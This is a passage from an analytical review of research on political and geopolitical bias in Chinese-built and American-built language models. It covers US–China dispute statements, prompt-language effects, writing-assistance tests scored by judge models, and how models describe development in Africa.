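Researchers can sort votes by subject, an advantage that would carry over to questions about development. The same archives hold motions on state aid to industry, tariffs and the size of the foreign aid budget. A score based only on those motions, and drawn from a legislature such as South Korea's or India's as well as European ones, would measure a model's position between state and market far better than 18 statements from 2001. Building it would take little work, because the voting records are public and Chen and colleagues have already automated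 their collection for three parliaments.

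## Do Chinese-built and American-built models take different sides when made to choose?

Chinese-built and American-built models usually take different sides in disputes between Beijing and Washington. The Chinese-built models pick answers closer to Beijing's position, and both groups move toward that position when the question is in Mandarin. The difference is largest on Taiwan and smallest on money and trade. There is much less evidence on whether the two groups disagree about how far a state should direct its economy, and that evidence is mixed.

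### Asking every question both ways

A 2026 experiment handled acquiescence better than the political compass does. The researchers tested five Chinese-built models (from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu), five American-built models (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and xAI) and one from the French company Mistral. They wrote one statement on each of seven US–China disputes, in English and Mandarin, and offered the same four answers as the compass.

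Every statement also has a reversed form. On the Belt and Road, the direct form begins "China's Belt and Road Initiative functions more as a genuine development program" and ends "than as an instrument of geopolitical influence". The reversed form only swaps the two descriptions. Each model answered each form 64 times in each language, with randomly drawn instructions before and after the statement, for a total of 11 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 64 = 19,712 answers.

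This is balanced keying, a technique from survey psychology. "Strongly disagree" scores −2, "disagree" −1, "agree" +1 and "strongly agree" +2. Where agreement is the pro-China answer, the researchers flip the sign, so that negative scores always mean pro-China and positive ones pro-US. The net lean is the average of the scores on the two forms. The swing is half the difference between those scores and measures how much the answer depends on which form the model saw.

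Here is the arithmetic for three imaginary models on the Belt and Road statement, where only the direct form needs the flip.

| Answer to the direct form | Answer to the reversed form | Scores | Net lean | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | −1 and +1 | 0 | 1 |
| agree | disagree | −1 and −1 | −1 | 0 |
| strongly agree | agree | −2 and +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The first model agrees with two statements that contradict each other, so it has no position on the Belt and Road. The second reverses its answer when the statement reverses, which is what a respondent with a real view would do. A test with only the direct form would give both of them −1. The third has a slight pro-China lean under a strong habit of agreeing. (Swing also picks up a preference for whichever description comes first, since the reversed form changes the order too.)

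Mistral Small tended to agree with statements regardless of which side they favored. Its average answer before sign-flipping was +1.22, somewhat stronger than "agree", but its net lean was only 0.05. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus tended to disagree overall, averaging −0.54 before sign-flipping, but had a net lean of −0.73 toward China.

The researchers report the same swing, 0.22, for both models and conclude that they are equally prone to acquiescence. The figure for Mistral can't be right. Agreement with the direct form is pro-US on four of the seven topics and pro-China on the other three. A model that agreed with everything would have a swing of 1 on every topic, but its half-difference would be +1 on four topics and −1 on three. Averaging those before dropping the sign gives 1/7, or 0.14. The reported swings appear to come from an average of this kind, a problem that doesn't affect the net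 leans.

### Seven disputes, eleven models

The five Chinese-built models had an average net lean of −0.746, and the five American-built models averaged +0.12. All five Chinese-built models were on China's side of zero, from −0.35 for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 to −1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The American-built models fell on both sides, from −0.29 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to +0.52 for GPT-4o mini.

The two groups' scores don't overlap, though GLM and Gemini are only 0.07 points apart. Of the 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, only two separate the groups completely, so this would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. After a correction for testing 11 models, four of the Chinese-built models had scores distinguishable from zero, and none of the American-built ones did.

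The gap of 0.87 between the groups is firmer evidence than either group's distance from zero. A score of zero means only that a model's answers balanced out on the seven sentences the researchers wrote, and a well-informed, impartial person might score +0.4 or −0.4 on them. The scores therefore don't show that Chinese-built models are partisan and American-built ones neutral.

The gap also varies a great deal by topic. The averages below are rounded, so a gap can differ from them by 0.01.

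| Topic | The pro-China answer | Chinese-built | American-built | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to the dollar | They are legitimate diversification | −1.16 | −1.02 | 0.14 |
| US tariffs on Chinese goods | They mostly disrupt trade | −0.77 | −0.39 | 0.38 |
| US limits on chip sales to China | They mostly stifle innovation | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road | It is mostly a development programme | −0.72 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
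| South China Sea | China's claims rest on sovereign rights | −0.94 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| US sanctions over Xinjiang | They mostly intrude on China's affairs | −0.98 | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| US commitment to defend Taiwan | It mostly undermines stability | −0.68 | 0.82 | 1.50 |

On the dollar, every model, Chinese-built or American-built, leaned toward the pro-China answer on average. On tariffs, GPT-5.3 scored −1.25, further toward China than any of the Chinese-built models. On chips, the Chinese-built models averaged almost exactly zero, and in English both DeepSeek and Qwen leaned toward the view that American restrictions do more to protect security. The gaps between the two groups were widest on three disputes about territory and human rights, which have the least to do with economic development.

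### The Belt and Road in two languages

Switching from English to Mandarin moved the average score by −0.837, almost exactly as much as switching from an American-built to a Chinese-built model. All 11 models' average scores across the seven topics moved toward China, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 became more pro-US in Mandarin on both Taiwan and chips.

The researchers repeated the test in Portuguese to see whether any language other than English would have the same effect. The average shift was only −0.12, and three of the 11 models didn't move toward China at all. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) also found that 15 of 17 models took different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English.

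The Belt and Road statement is the closest of the seven to the subject of development, and these are its scores.

| Model | Developer origin | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | −0.56 | −1.91 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite (ByteDance) | China | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | China | 0.00 | −1.79 |
| GLM 5.1 (Zhipu) | China | 0.55 | −1.38 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 0.58 | −1.94 |
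| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google) | US | 0.20 | −0.58 |
| GPT-5.3 (OpenAI) | US | 1.00 | −0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | US | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | US | 1.12 | −1.63 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | US | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small | France | 0.25 | 0.00 |

On the Belt and Road statement, language matters more than where the model was built. Switching from English to Mandarin shifts the Chinese-built average by about 1.7 points and the American-built average by about 1.4, while the gap between the two groups is 0.8 in English and 1.1 in Mandarin. In English, DeepSeek's answers are mildly pro-China on average, but GLM and MiniMax tend to describe the Belt and Road as a tool of influence. In Mandarin, Grok sides with China more than two of the five Chinese-built models do. Claude's answers hardly change between the two languages.

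A zero in the table can mean different things. Qwen took a side in every answer on this topic, so its English score of 0.00 must come from answers that cancelled each other out. Seed took no side in about 80 per cent of its answers, including nearly all of the English ones. The researchers scored refusals, balanced answers and replies they couldn't parse as zero, which treats a refusal the same as a balanced answer. They publish the rates of refusal and neutrality separately, and leaving such answers out didn't change which side any model favoured.

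Each topic also has only one statement. The one on the Belt and Road covers the programme's aims, but not whether Kenya's railway was worth its cost or whether borrowers can repay, and a model could easily lean one way on aims and the other on results. Since most developers contributed a single model, developer origin is confounded with everything else that distinguishes the companies, such as model size and training methods. The researchers accept this and call the link with origin an association. Origin, language and topic each account for about 9 per cent of the variation in answers. Two thirds of the variation remains after accounting for all three and their interactions, some of it random and much of it due to differences between models from the same country.

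### Pro-China is not pro-state

The scale runs from pro-China to pro-US, and neither end consistently corresponds to state-led or market-led development. On tariffs and chips, the pro-China answer is critical of government intervention, so a supporter of free markets might well choose it. On the Belt and Road, the pro-China answer is favourable to a state-financed programme. A language model that always preferred markets could therefore look pro-China on the first two topics and pro-US on the third.

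GPT-5.3's score on tariffs may reflect the low opinion of tariffs in much of the economics writing its developer trained it on. The experiment can't distinguish that from sympathy for Beijing, because its only tariff questions are about American tariffs on China.

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether models rate the same policy differently depending on who supports it. Four models rated two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber attacks. Each proposal was randomly presented as having the support of the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5 gave the proposals an average of 80.5 with American support and 66.6 with Chinese support, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 85.0 and 49.9. Even for the customs platform, which would cut paperwork for traders, Chinese support lowered Gemini's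 rating by 27.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 8.

DeepSeek's model rated the proposals almost the same with American support (85.2) as with Chinese support (84.8). When the prompt also asked for a short justification, the ratings fell to 74.8 with American support and 61.5 with Chinese support. The justifications mentioned data sharing and trust. In the seven-topic experiment, by contrast, a DeepSeek model was the most pro-China.

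Chupilkin notes that some of these penalties may be reasonable, because who supports a data system can affect whether other countries will join it. He also ran each combination only ten times. His result still matters for testing models' views on development, because a model that gives a Chinese-backed port or railway a low rating may be reacting to China and have no objection to state finance.

A model's geopolitical bias does not always depend on where its developer is based. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refused to help users gain power or take it from others, and found that Chinese-built and American-built models were biased in the same direction.

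### Choosing between a socialist and a capitalist article

Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, came closer to testing economic ideology. They took 1,048 financial news headlines and had seven small open-weight models write two articles on each, one as a socialist journalist and one as a capitalist journalist. Each model then saw its own two articles in random order, without being told where they came from, and chose the one it preferred. They call this Socratic probing because the model judges its own work and nobody else has to decide what counts as biased.

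They also ran a version with a third article, written with no instruction about perspective. The table shows the share of headlines for which each model chose each article.

| Model | Developer origin | Socialist, of two | Socialist, of three | Capitalist, of three | Neutral, of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | 67% | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| GLM-4 9B | China | 59% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
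| Gemma 2 9B | US | 54% | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Phi-4 14B | US | 49% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Ministral 8B | France | 49% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 47% | 27% | 39% | 33% |
| Command R7B | Canada | 45% | 26% | 34% | 40% |

When choosing between two articles, the Chinese-built models preferred the socialist one most often, and the other five were close to even. When choosing among three, Qwen chose the neutral article most often, and France's Ministral chose the socialist one more often than Qwen did. GLM still leaned toward socialism. Kennedy and colleagues' claim that Chinese-built models "strongly favor socialist perspectives" is based on only two such models and depends mostly on the two-way choice.

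The models' choices also depended on how the researchers prompted them. GLM and Qwen chose more evenly when the instruction to be a socialist or capitalist journalist came in the hidden system prompt than when it came from the user. Qwen's pattern of choices also differed noticeably when the researchers asked which article was less biased instead of which it preferred.

Ten human annotators read 500 of the articles with the giveaway words masked, and recognised the intended perspective 75 per cent of the time. So the articles did mostly differ as intended, but a preference between them is harder to interpret. If Qwen writes better prose from a socialist perspective, it could choose the socialist article for its quality. The articles also say little about development. On the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", the socialist version blames speculation for putting ordinary people at risk,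 and the capitalist version tells investors to welcome volatility. Neither view seems to match that of Park Chung Hee's planners, who steered credit into industry.

### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) first asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, with plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They introduced the forced choice only afterwards, in a new conversation, where they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported.

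GPT-4 tagged each figure with ideas such as "nationalisation" or "free market", based on the figure's English Wikipedia summary. The tags are adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to code party manifestos. A model's average rating of everyone with a given tag measured its attitude to that idea, relative to its other ratings and to other models.

The clearest differences were again political. American-built models answering in English were much more favorable toward Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese-built models answering in Chinese. The Chinese-built models were more favorable toward Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

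The economic tags give a more mixed picture:

- Western-built models were relatively critical of figures with the tags for nationalisation and Marxism, while Russian-built models were relatively favourable to both.
- Answers in Chinese, from models of any origin, were relatively favourable to figures associated with supply-side economics, which recommends incentives such as tax cuts for business.
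- Baidu's model favoured figures associated with economic strategy and central planning more than the other Chinese-built models did.
- Grok was warmer than Google's Gemini toward figures associated with centralised authority and economic self-reliance.

*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study's journal version, describes the Chinese-built models as favouring figures tied to state stability and economic control. That fits Baidu's model fairly well, but the second item on the list points toward markets. Tijl De Bie, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

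Tags also measure economic views only indirectly. A model might describe Park Chung Hee warmly because of South Korea's growth, because of his anti-communism, or because Korean encyclopaedias do. In each case, the model's rating of him would count toward every tag GPT-4 gave him.

### Chinese models with American answers

Surprisingly, given the earlier findings, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that all ten Chinese-built and ten American-built models they tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. They gave the models two questionnaires that thousands of Chinese and American people had already answered. One has 36 statements on moral values such as care, loyalty and authority. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce or the death penalty can be justified.

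The researchers compared patterns of answers using cosine similarity, after adjusting for each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. On the World Values Survey questions, models were on average 0.30 closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones. Based on the regression, this gap was about 0.315 for American-built models and 0.285 for Chinese-built ones. The effect of developer origin was therefore in the expected direction, but only about a tenth the size of the overall lean toward American answers. On the moral questionnaire, developer origin had no detectable effect in the main comparison. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the lean toward American answers only slightly.

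A few questions accounted for much of the result. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. They also gave higher ratings to statements about caring for others.

Haslett and colleagues used only the World Values Survey's ethics questions, none of which concerns the economy. The closest asks about claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to, which is a question about cheating. Their study therefore has no results on state ownership or competition, and it isn't evidence that Chinese-built models share American views on markets. The survey has questions on both topics. One, which *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) includes in a test of how well models imitate survey respondents, asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 ("Private ownership of business should be increased")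 to 10 (government ownership should be increased). Another, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), runs from competition being good to competition being harmful.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

Someone can approve of divorce and also believe that Taiwan belongs to China. Plenty of people in Shanghai do. A developer that trains a model on a great deal of English text, and then takes particular care over topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, could easily produce the same combination. (Where these differences enter is a separate question, though Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces geopolitical bias to the training that follows pretraining.)

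The studies also differ in that Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, while the seven-topic experiment compared models with one another. Even if all 20 models in the survey study are close to the American respondents, the Chinese-built ones could still be slightly closer to the Chinese respondents than the American-built ones are. The seven-topic experiment would detect only that difference between the two groups of models. It includes no human answers, so it can't show whether −0.746 is close to what people in China think or far short of it.

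Language widens the gap between Chinese-built and American-built models in some comparisons but not in others. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese-built models answering in Chinese with American-built models answering in English, which combined the effects of origin and language. On the Belt and Road statement, that comparison would give a gap of about 2.5 points, three times the gap when both groups answer in English. The comparison fairly describes what users in the two countries see, but the English-only gap is the relevant one for a ministry in Addis Ababa that asks in English.

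The socialist articles and the tariff answers are harder to reconcile. Chinese-built models chose the socialist article more often in one study, but in another they chose the answer on tariffs that a free trader would give. Either a bias toward China, which the tariffs hurt, or a bias against tariffs in general would explain the tariff answers. In the second case, the choice of socialist articles could reflect an emphasis on ordinary people's welfare that has little to do with trade. The studies also used models about two generations apart, so there may be no inconsistency to explain.

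Balanced keying could help distinguish a national lean from a lean toward state-led development. Researchers could pair the statement "Government subsidies for chip factories do more to build competitive firms than to waste public money" with a reversed version that swaps the two outcomes. They would ask about subsidies in China, in the United States and in a country outside the rivalry, such as Brazil. A model that supports China's subsidies but opposes America's has a national lean, while one that supports all three leans toward state-led development, regardless of which country built the model.

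## What do models write about Chinese technology policy, American protectionism and Chinese aid?

Few people ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They are more likely to ask for an essay, a speech or a briefing, which may favour one side even though they didn't ask for an opinion. On Chinese technology policy and Chinese aid, four models from 2024 and 2025 wrote quite different texts in Chinese and in English, but the developer's country made almost no difference. It mattered more for texts about how China's electric-vehicle boom affects the United States. Neither language nor the developer's country mattered much for texts about American protectionism.

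### Prompts built from real requests

Paul Röttger, who led the 2024 review of political compass papers, later built an open-ended test called *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026). They started with 1.77 million opening messages that real users had sent to models and filtered these down to about 32,000 on political matters. They then grouped the messages by topic and took 212 issues from the groups, such as "AI regulation" and "the Chinese Communist Revolution".

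About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing. Graduate students replaced the subject of each message with a blank and cut any words that took a side, but kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a template for a "poeem" about any issue. This gave 3,916 templates. Each of the 212 issues has three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every template with every framing of every issue produces 2,490,576 prompts, but using 250 templates per issue gave almost the same results as using 1,000.

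A judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, then gives each text one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. A "mostly pro" text might praise the policy but end with one caveat. The judge in this study was Llama 3.1 70B. On 500 texts that people had also labelled, it classified three of the 200 supportive texts as opposed and none of the 147 opposed texts as supportive. Most of its errors were between "only" and "mostly".

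For each of the ten models in the study, at least half of the texts had the same label on 70 per cent or more of the neutrally framed issues. The models also wrote similar texts to one another. They differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. On internet restrictions in China, DeepSeek and Qwen were often neutral while the other models were critical. On China's political system, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote mostly positive texts while the others leaned negative. All the prompts were in English, so the study could not test whether the prompt's language affects what models write.

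### Sixty issues from two countries' newspapers

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) extended the method to Chinese. They collected 6,382 American news articles about China and 6,992 Chinese news articles about the United States, grouped them by topic, and chose 30 issues from each set. The China-related issues therefore reflect the interests of American journalists, such as cyber-espionage and investments in Africa, and the US-related issues reflect those of Chinese journalists, such as gun violence and protectionism.

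They translated the 60 issues and 100 IssueBench templates by hand. With 3 framings and 2 languages, this gave 36,000 prompts per model. Two of the models were American (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.3) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3). The published results cover 12,000 texts per model, which corresponds to one framing, presumably the neutral one.

A judge model that graded Chinese texts more generously than English ones would create a language effect where none existed. To guard against this, Lim and Röttger had two native speakers of each language label 250 texts in that language, with a third person settling disagreements. The labellers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then compared six candidate judges with the human labels.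 They scored each with macro F1, which penalises both wrongly applying a label and failing to apply it, and counts all six labels equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. When they merged "only" and "mostly", its overall score rose from 0.81 to 0.87. The judge was thus about equally accurate in both languages, although 250 texts per language is too few to rule out a modest difference. (Whether a model should grade such texts at all is a larger question.)

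The table adds the "only" and "mostly" labels together. The remaining texts were neutral, apart from a few refusals.

| Model | Prompt language | China-related issues: pro | China-related issues: con | US-related issues: pro | US-related issues: con |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | English | 11% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chinese | 31% | 18% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | English | 12% | 40% | 21% | 18% |
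| Llama 3.3 | Chinese | 22% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 16% | 34% | 14% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | 38% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 | English | 13% | 27% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 | Chinese | 39% | 11% | 14% | 30% |

In English, all four models, including the two Chinese-built ones, wrote more critical texts than supportive ones on the China-related issues. In Chinese, only Llama did.

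Lim and Röttger also conclude that models write more positively about US-related issues in English, but these totals support that only for the Chinese-built models. DeepSeek and Qwen wrote many more critical texts in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4o mini and Llama were slightly more favourable in Chinese. The totals are also hard to interpret because some "US-related" issues aren't really about American policy. For example, one issue is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia "in opposition to the U.S.", and a text that supports those ties isn't pro-American.

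### How far apart are two sets of texts?

To compare all six labels at once, Lim and Röttger use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose *p* is a label's share of the English texts, *q* is its share of the Chinese texts, and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence adds up the following over the six labels:

½ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of labels and 1 if they have no label in common. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the English and the Chinese pile, draws a text from it at random, and tells a friend only the text's label. The divergence measures how much the friend learns about which pile was chosen, and at 1 the friend can always identify it.

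Here is the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 on the China-related issues.

| Label | English | Chinese | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 10.9% | 30.2% | 20.55% | 0.034 |
| Mostly pro | 5.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 0.002 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 49.4% | 43.4% | 46.4% | 0.001 |
| Mostly con | 23.1% | 11.2% | 17.15% | 0.015 |
| Only con | 11.0% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 0.014 |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.010 |

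For "only pro", the English half is ½ × 0.109 × log₂(0.109/0.2055) = −0.050 and the Chinese half is ½ × 0.302 × log₂(0.302/0.2055) = 0.084, and they add up to 0.034. The six contributions add up to 0.077 before rounding. Although this is low on a scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to the share of supportive texts rising from 16 to 38 per cent.

The divergence has no sign, so it can't show which set of texts is more favourable. It is also never exactly zero in practice. Each model wrote 100 texts per issue in each language, and two batches of that size drawn from the same mix of labels would have a divergence of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 by chance.

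Across all 60 issues, the average divergence was 0.0663 between prompt languages and 0.0559 between developer origins, a small but statistically detectable difference (p = 0.038). Language had the larger average effect on China-related issues (0.108, against 0.083 for origin), while origin had the larger effect on US-related issues (0.058, against 0.044 for language). Two issues, Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, account for over a third of the total origin effect on China-related issues. Without them, the average origin effect on China-related issues falls to 0.057.

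### Technology, aid, electric cars and tariffs

None of the 60 issues is about whether a government should direct its economy, but several concern economic strategy. The last column shows whether one effect was reliably larger than the other.

| Issue | Developer origin | Prompt language | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's push for tech self-reliance | 0.010 | 0.211 | language (p = 0.004) |
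| China's rising influence in global humanitarian aid and development | 0.012 | 0.127 | language (p = 0.004) |
| Chinese investments in Africa | 0.022 | 0.075 | unclear (p = 0.109) |
| China's 2024 economic stimulus measures | 0.020 | 0.059 | unclear (p = 0.073) |
| The impact of China's EV boom on the US | 0.075 | 0.024 | origin (p = 0.049) |
| US protectionist policies | 0.036 | 0.037 | neither (p = 0.683) |
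| US economic policy | 0.029 | 0.011 | origin (p = 0.004) |
| US semiconductor export controls on China | 0.043 | 0.039 | neither (p = 0.808) |

Technological self-reliance is the closest of these to state-led development, since the Chinese government pursues it with subsidies and state investment funds for domestic producers. It had the fourth-largest language effect of all 60 issues, but the difference between Chinese-built and American-built models was no larger than chance would produce. The p-values appear to come from a rank test that compares four language effects (one per model) with eight origin effects (four pairs of models in two languages). The lowest possible p-value in such a test is 0.004, which would mean that every model changed more between languages than any American-built model differed from any Chinese-built one.

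The change was presumably toward support in Chinese, as it was for all four models on China-related issues overall. Some of the change could come from the translation, because the Chinese version of the issue means roughly "China promoting technological autonomy", which sounds more approving than the English "push".

The pattern for aid is similar but weaker. No model refused to write about it in either language. But the issue concerns China's *influence* in aid, so a text could welcome China as a donor without claiming that its aid raises growth, or worry about its influence while accepting that the aid works. The results for investments in Africa are in the same direction but less clear.

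Electric vehicles are the exception, with an origin effect three times the language effect. In English, they were among the three US-related issues on which the Chinese-built and American-built models differed most. The p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence, because about three of 60 such tests would fall below 0.05 by chance. A "pro" label is also ambiguous here, because a favourable text could come from a free-trader who wants cheap cars for American buyers or from an admirer of the Chinese subsidies that helped make the cars cheap.

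The four models wrote fairly similar texts about American protectionism in both languages, though it was one of the five US-related issues on which Llama's texts changed most with language. The texts could be similar without being neutral, since "protectionist" is usually a criticism and the four models might all be equally critical.

Writing in Chinese changed models' texts on American protectionism less than a fifth as much as their texts on Chinese self-reliance. In both cases a government supports domestic producers, so the two changes should have been about the same size if Chinese prompts made models favour state intervention in general. A shift toward China explains the difference more simply than a shift toward state-led development. But two opposing shifts could also have cancelled out on protectionism, one in favour of intervention and the other against the United States. Here too,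 adding a country outside the rivalry would help to separate them.

### Newer models

The developers have since replaced all four models, and nobody seems to have tested their successors on the same 60 issues. The closest later study is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026). Before Sweden's election in September 2026, it had six models write in Swedish about 107 policy proposals, using 77 IssueBench templates. The positions of the Chinese-built DeepSeek V4 Pro were close to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large. Grok 4.3, an American-built model, was the outlier, mainly because of its texts on migration, crime and gender. So a Chinese-built model doesn't necessarily stand out on subjects that matter little to Beijing.

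The Swedish proposals include state subsidies for nuclear power stations, state ownership in the defence industry and more development aid, which all concern the role of the state more directly than most of the US–China issues do. But the "neutral" prompts are less neutral than Lim and Röttger's. One asks for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a text in favour. With these prompts, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading that as political support. They had not yet finished checking their judge model against human labels.

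Ko (2026), who tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites earlier work by Zhou and Zhang in which GPT models took more pro-China positions in Chinese on the trade war as well. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses 5,600 pairs of prompts to compare how seven American, European and Chinese open-weight models analyse international conflicts. As a check, the researchers have the judge model grade the answers again with the countries' names hidden. The same check would help in studies of industrial policy, because a judge model might grade a text about subsidies differently when the subsidies are identified as Chinese.

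### Two encyclopedia articles on the Belt and Road

LLMpedia is a research project in which models write encyclopedia articles from memory, without searching the web. Two of its articles, both in English, cover the Belt and Road Initiative, one by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the other by DeepSeek V3.2. One article from each model can illustrate what a difference might look like, but it can't establish that either model leans one way.

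DeepSeek's article, LLMpedia's *Belt and Road Initiative*, is closer than GPT-5-mini's to the Chinese government's description of the programme's aims. It says the programme seeks to "enhance regional connectivity and embrace a brighter shared future", which is nearly the government's own wording. It credits the idea of a shared future to Xi Jinping, and also describes the programme as a way of promoting soft power. GPT-5-mini's article, LLMpedia's *China's Belt and Road Initiative*, describes the aims as wider transport, energy and trade links. Its first paragraph also mentions a debate over the programme's economic returns and "geopolitical ambitions".

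The DeepSeek article is blunter about debt than the GPT-5-mini article. It states as fact that the lending "significantly increased debt exposure for nations like Sri Lanka and Zambia", attributes the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" to critics, and mentions the renegotiation over Sri Lanka's port at Hambantota. The GPT-5-mini article lists countries that have borrowed heavily or restructured their debt, and includes "debt distress" in Sri Lanka and Zambia among the allegations against the programme. Neither article gives interest rates or says how much of these countries' debt China holds, which a reader would need to know to judge the claim.

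The GPT-5-mini article names many more critics than the DeepSeek article, including the World Bank, the IMF, Amnesty International, Greenpeace and several governments, with complaints about corruption, secretive contracts, labour disputes and environmental damage. The DeepSeek article names the United States, the European Union, India and Human Rights Watch, and is more specific about India's objection to the part of the programme that runs through Kashmir. Only the DeepSeek article directly states the main argument in favour, that the programme "spurs growth in developing economies", which it attributes to proponents.

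Both articles contain mistakes. DeepSeek's article calls the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a Chinese state-owned bank, although about a hundred governments own it. It also mentions that Italy was the first G7 country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, but omits that Italy left in 2023. GPT-5-mini's article lists Australia as a partner, although only the state of Victoria signed an agreement, which the federal government cancelled in 2021. A judge model using IssueBench's labels would probably still mark both articles as neutral.

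## How do models explain development and foreign aid in Africa?

The best-known American-built models give a checklist close to the World Bank's when asked how African countries can develop. The evidence comes from a study of 16 answers, too few to show how often the models answer this way. The study is useful mainly because it examines what the answers leave out.

### Sixteen answers from four models

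McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, put four questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026:

- how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ
- how countries in Africa can develop
- what developing countries need
- how aid organisations ought to operate in Africa

Each model answered each question once. (The rest of the study consists of 96 short stories about people with South African names, and concerns race and gender.)

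On the first question, all four models described the terms as too simple but still used them, comparing incomes, infrastructure, life expectancy and literacy. They listed developing countries' needs as governance, infrastructure, education, economic diversification, technology and resilience to climate change. For aid organisations, they recommended local ownership, training, accountability to aid recipients, and "decolonisation" of the aid system. McKenna and Tshuma call the answers "progressive within the limits of the progressive consensus".

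They found no mention of Walter Rodney, the Guyanese historian who argued in 1972 that Europe had made Africa poor by extracting its wealth. They also found no mention of Samir Amin, the Egyptian economist who wanted poor countries to put domestic needs ahead of the demands of world markets, or Julius Nyerere, the Tanzanian president who tried to build socialism around farming villages. One answer from Claude cited *Dead Aid*, the 2009 book by the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, as a sign that people disagree about aid.

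McKenna and Tshuma argue that an answer can be biased by what it leaves out. A student who reads one of these answers gets a competent summary of mainstream development economics, with a few sentences on colonialism, but doesn't learn that African scholars have questioned the whole framework. Fact-checking the answer wouldn't reveal the omission, because every sentence could be true.

### Missing names and missing arguments

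The argument about omission is good, but the sample is too small to support general claims about models. If a model named Rodney in a quarter of its answers to the first question, there would still be a 32 per cent chance that none of four answers mentioned him (0.75⁴). McKenna and Tshuma also read the answers for broad themes, without a fixed list of items and rules for counting them, so another reader couldn't repeat the count. They describe their findings as "analytically suggestive rather than definitive".

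They tested no Chinese-built model and asked only in English. Asking only in English may matter more, because Lim and Röttger found that the prompt language changed what models wrote about China's role in aid far more than the developer's country did.

It's also unclear which authors a short answer should cite. Someone who asks what developing countries need probably wants advice, and a few hundred words of advice can reasonably name no economists. Amin's absence would matter more if the answers had cited Western economists instead, but McKenna and Tshuma don't report whether the answers did. They accept that models can write about African thinkers when asked. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no significant bias against scholars from developing countries when three models recommended academic papers.

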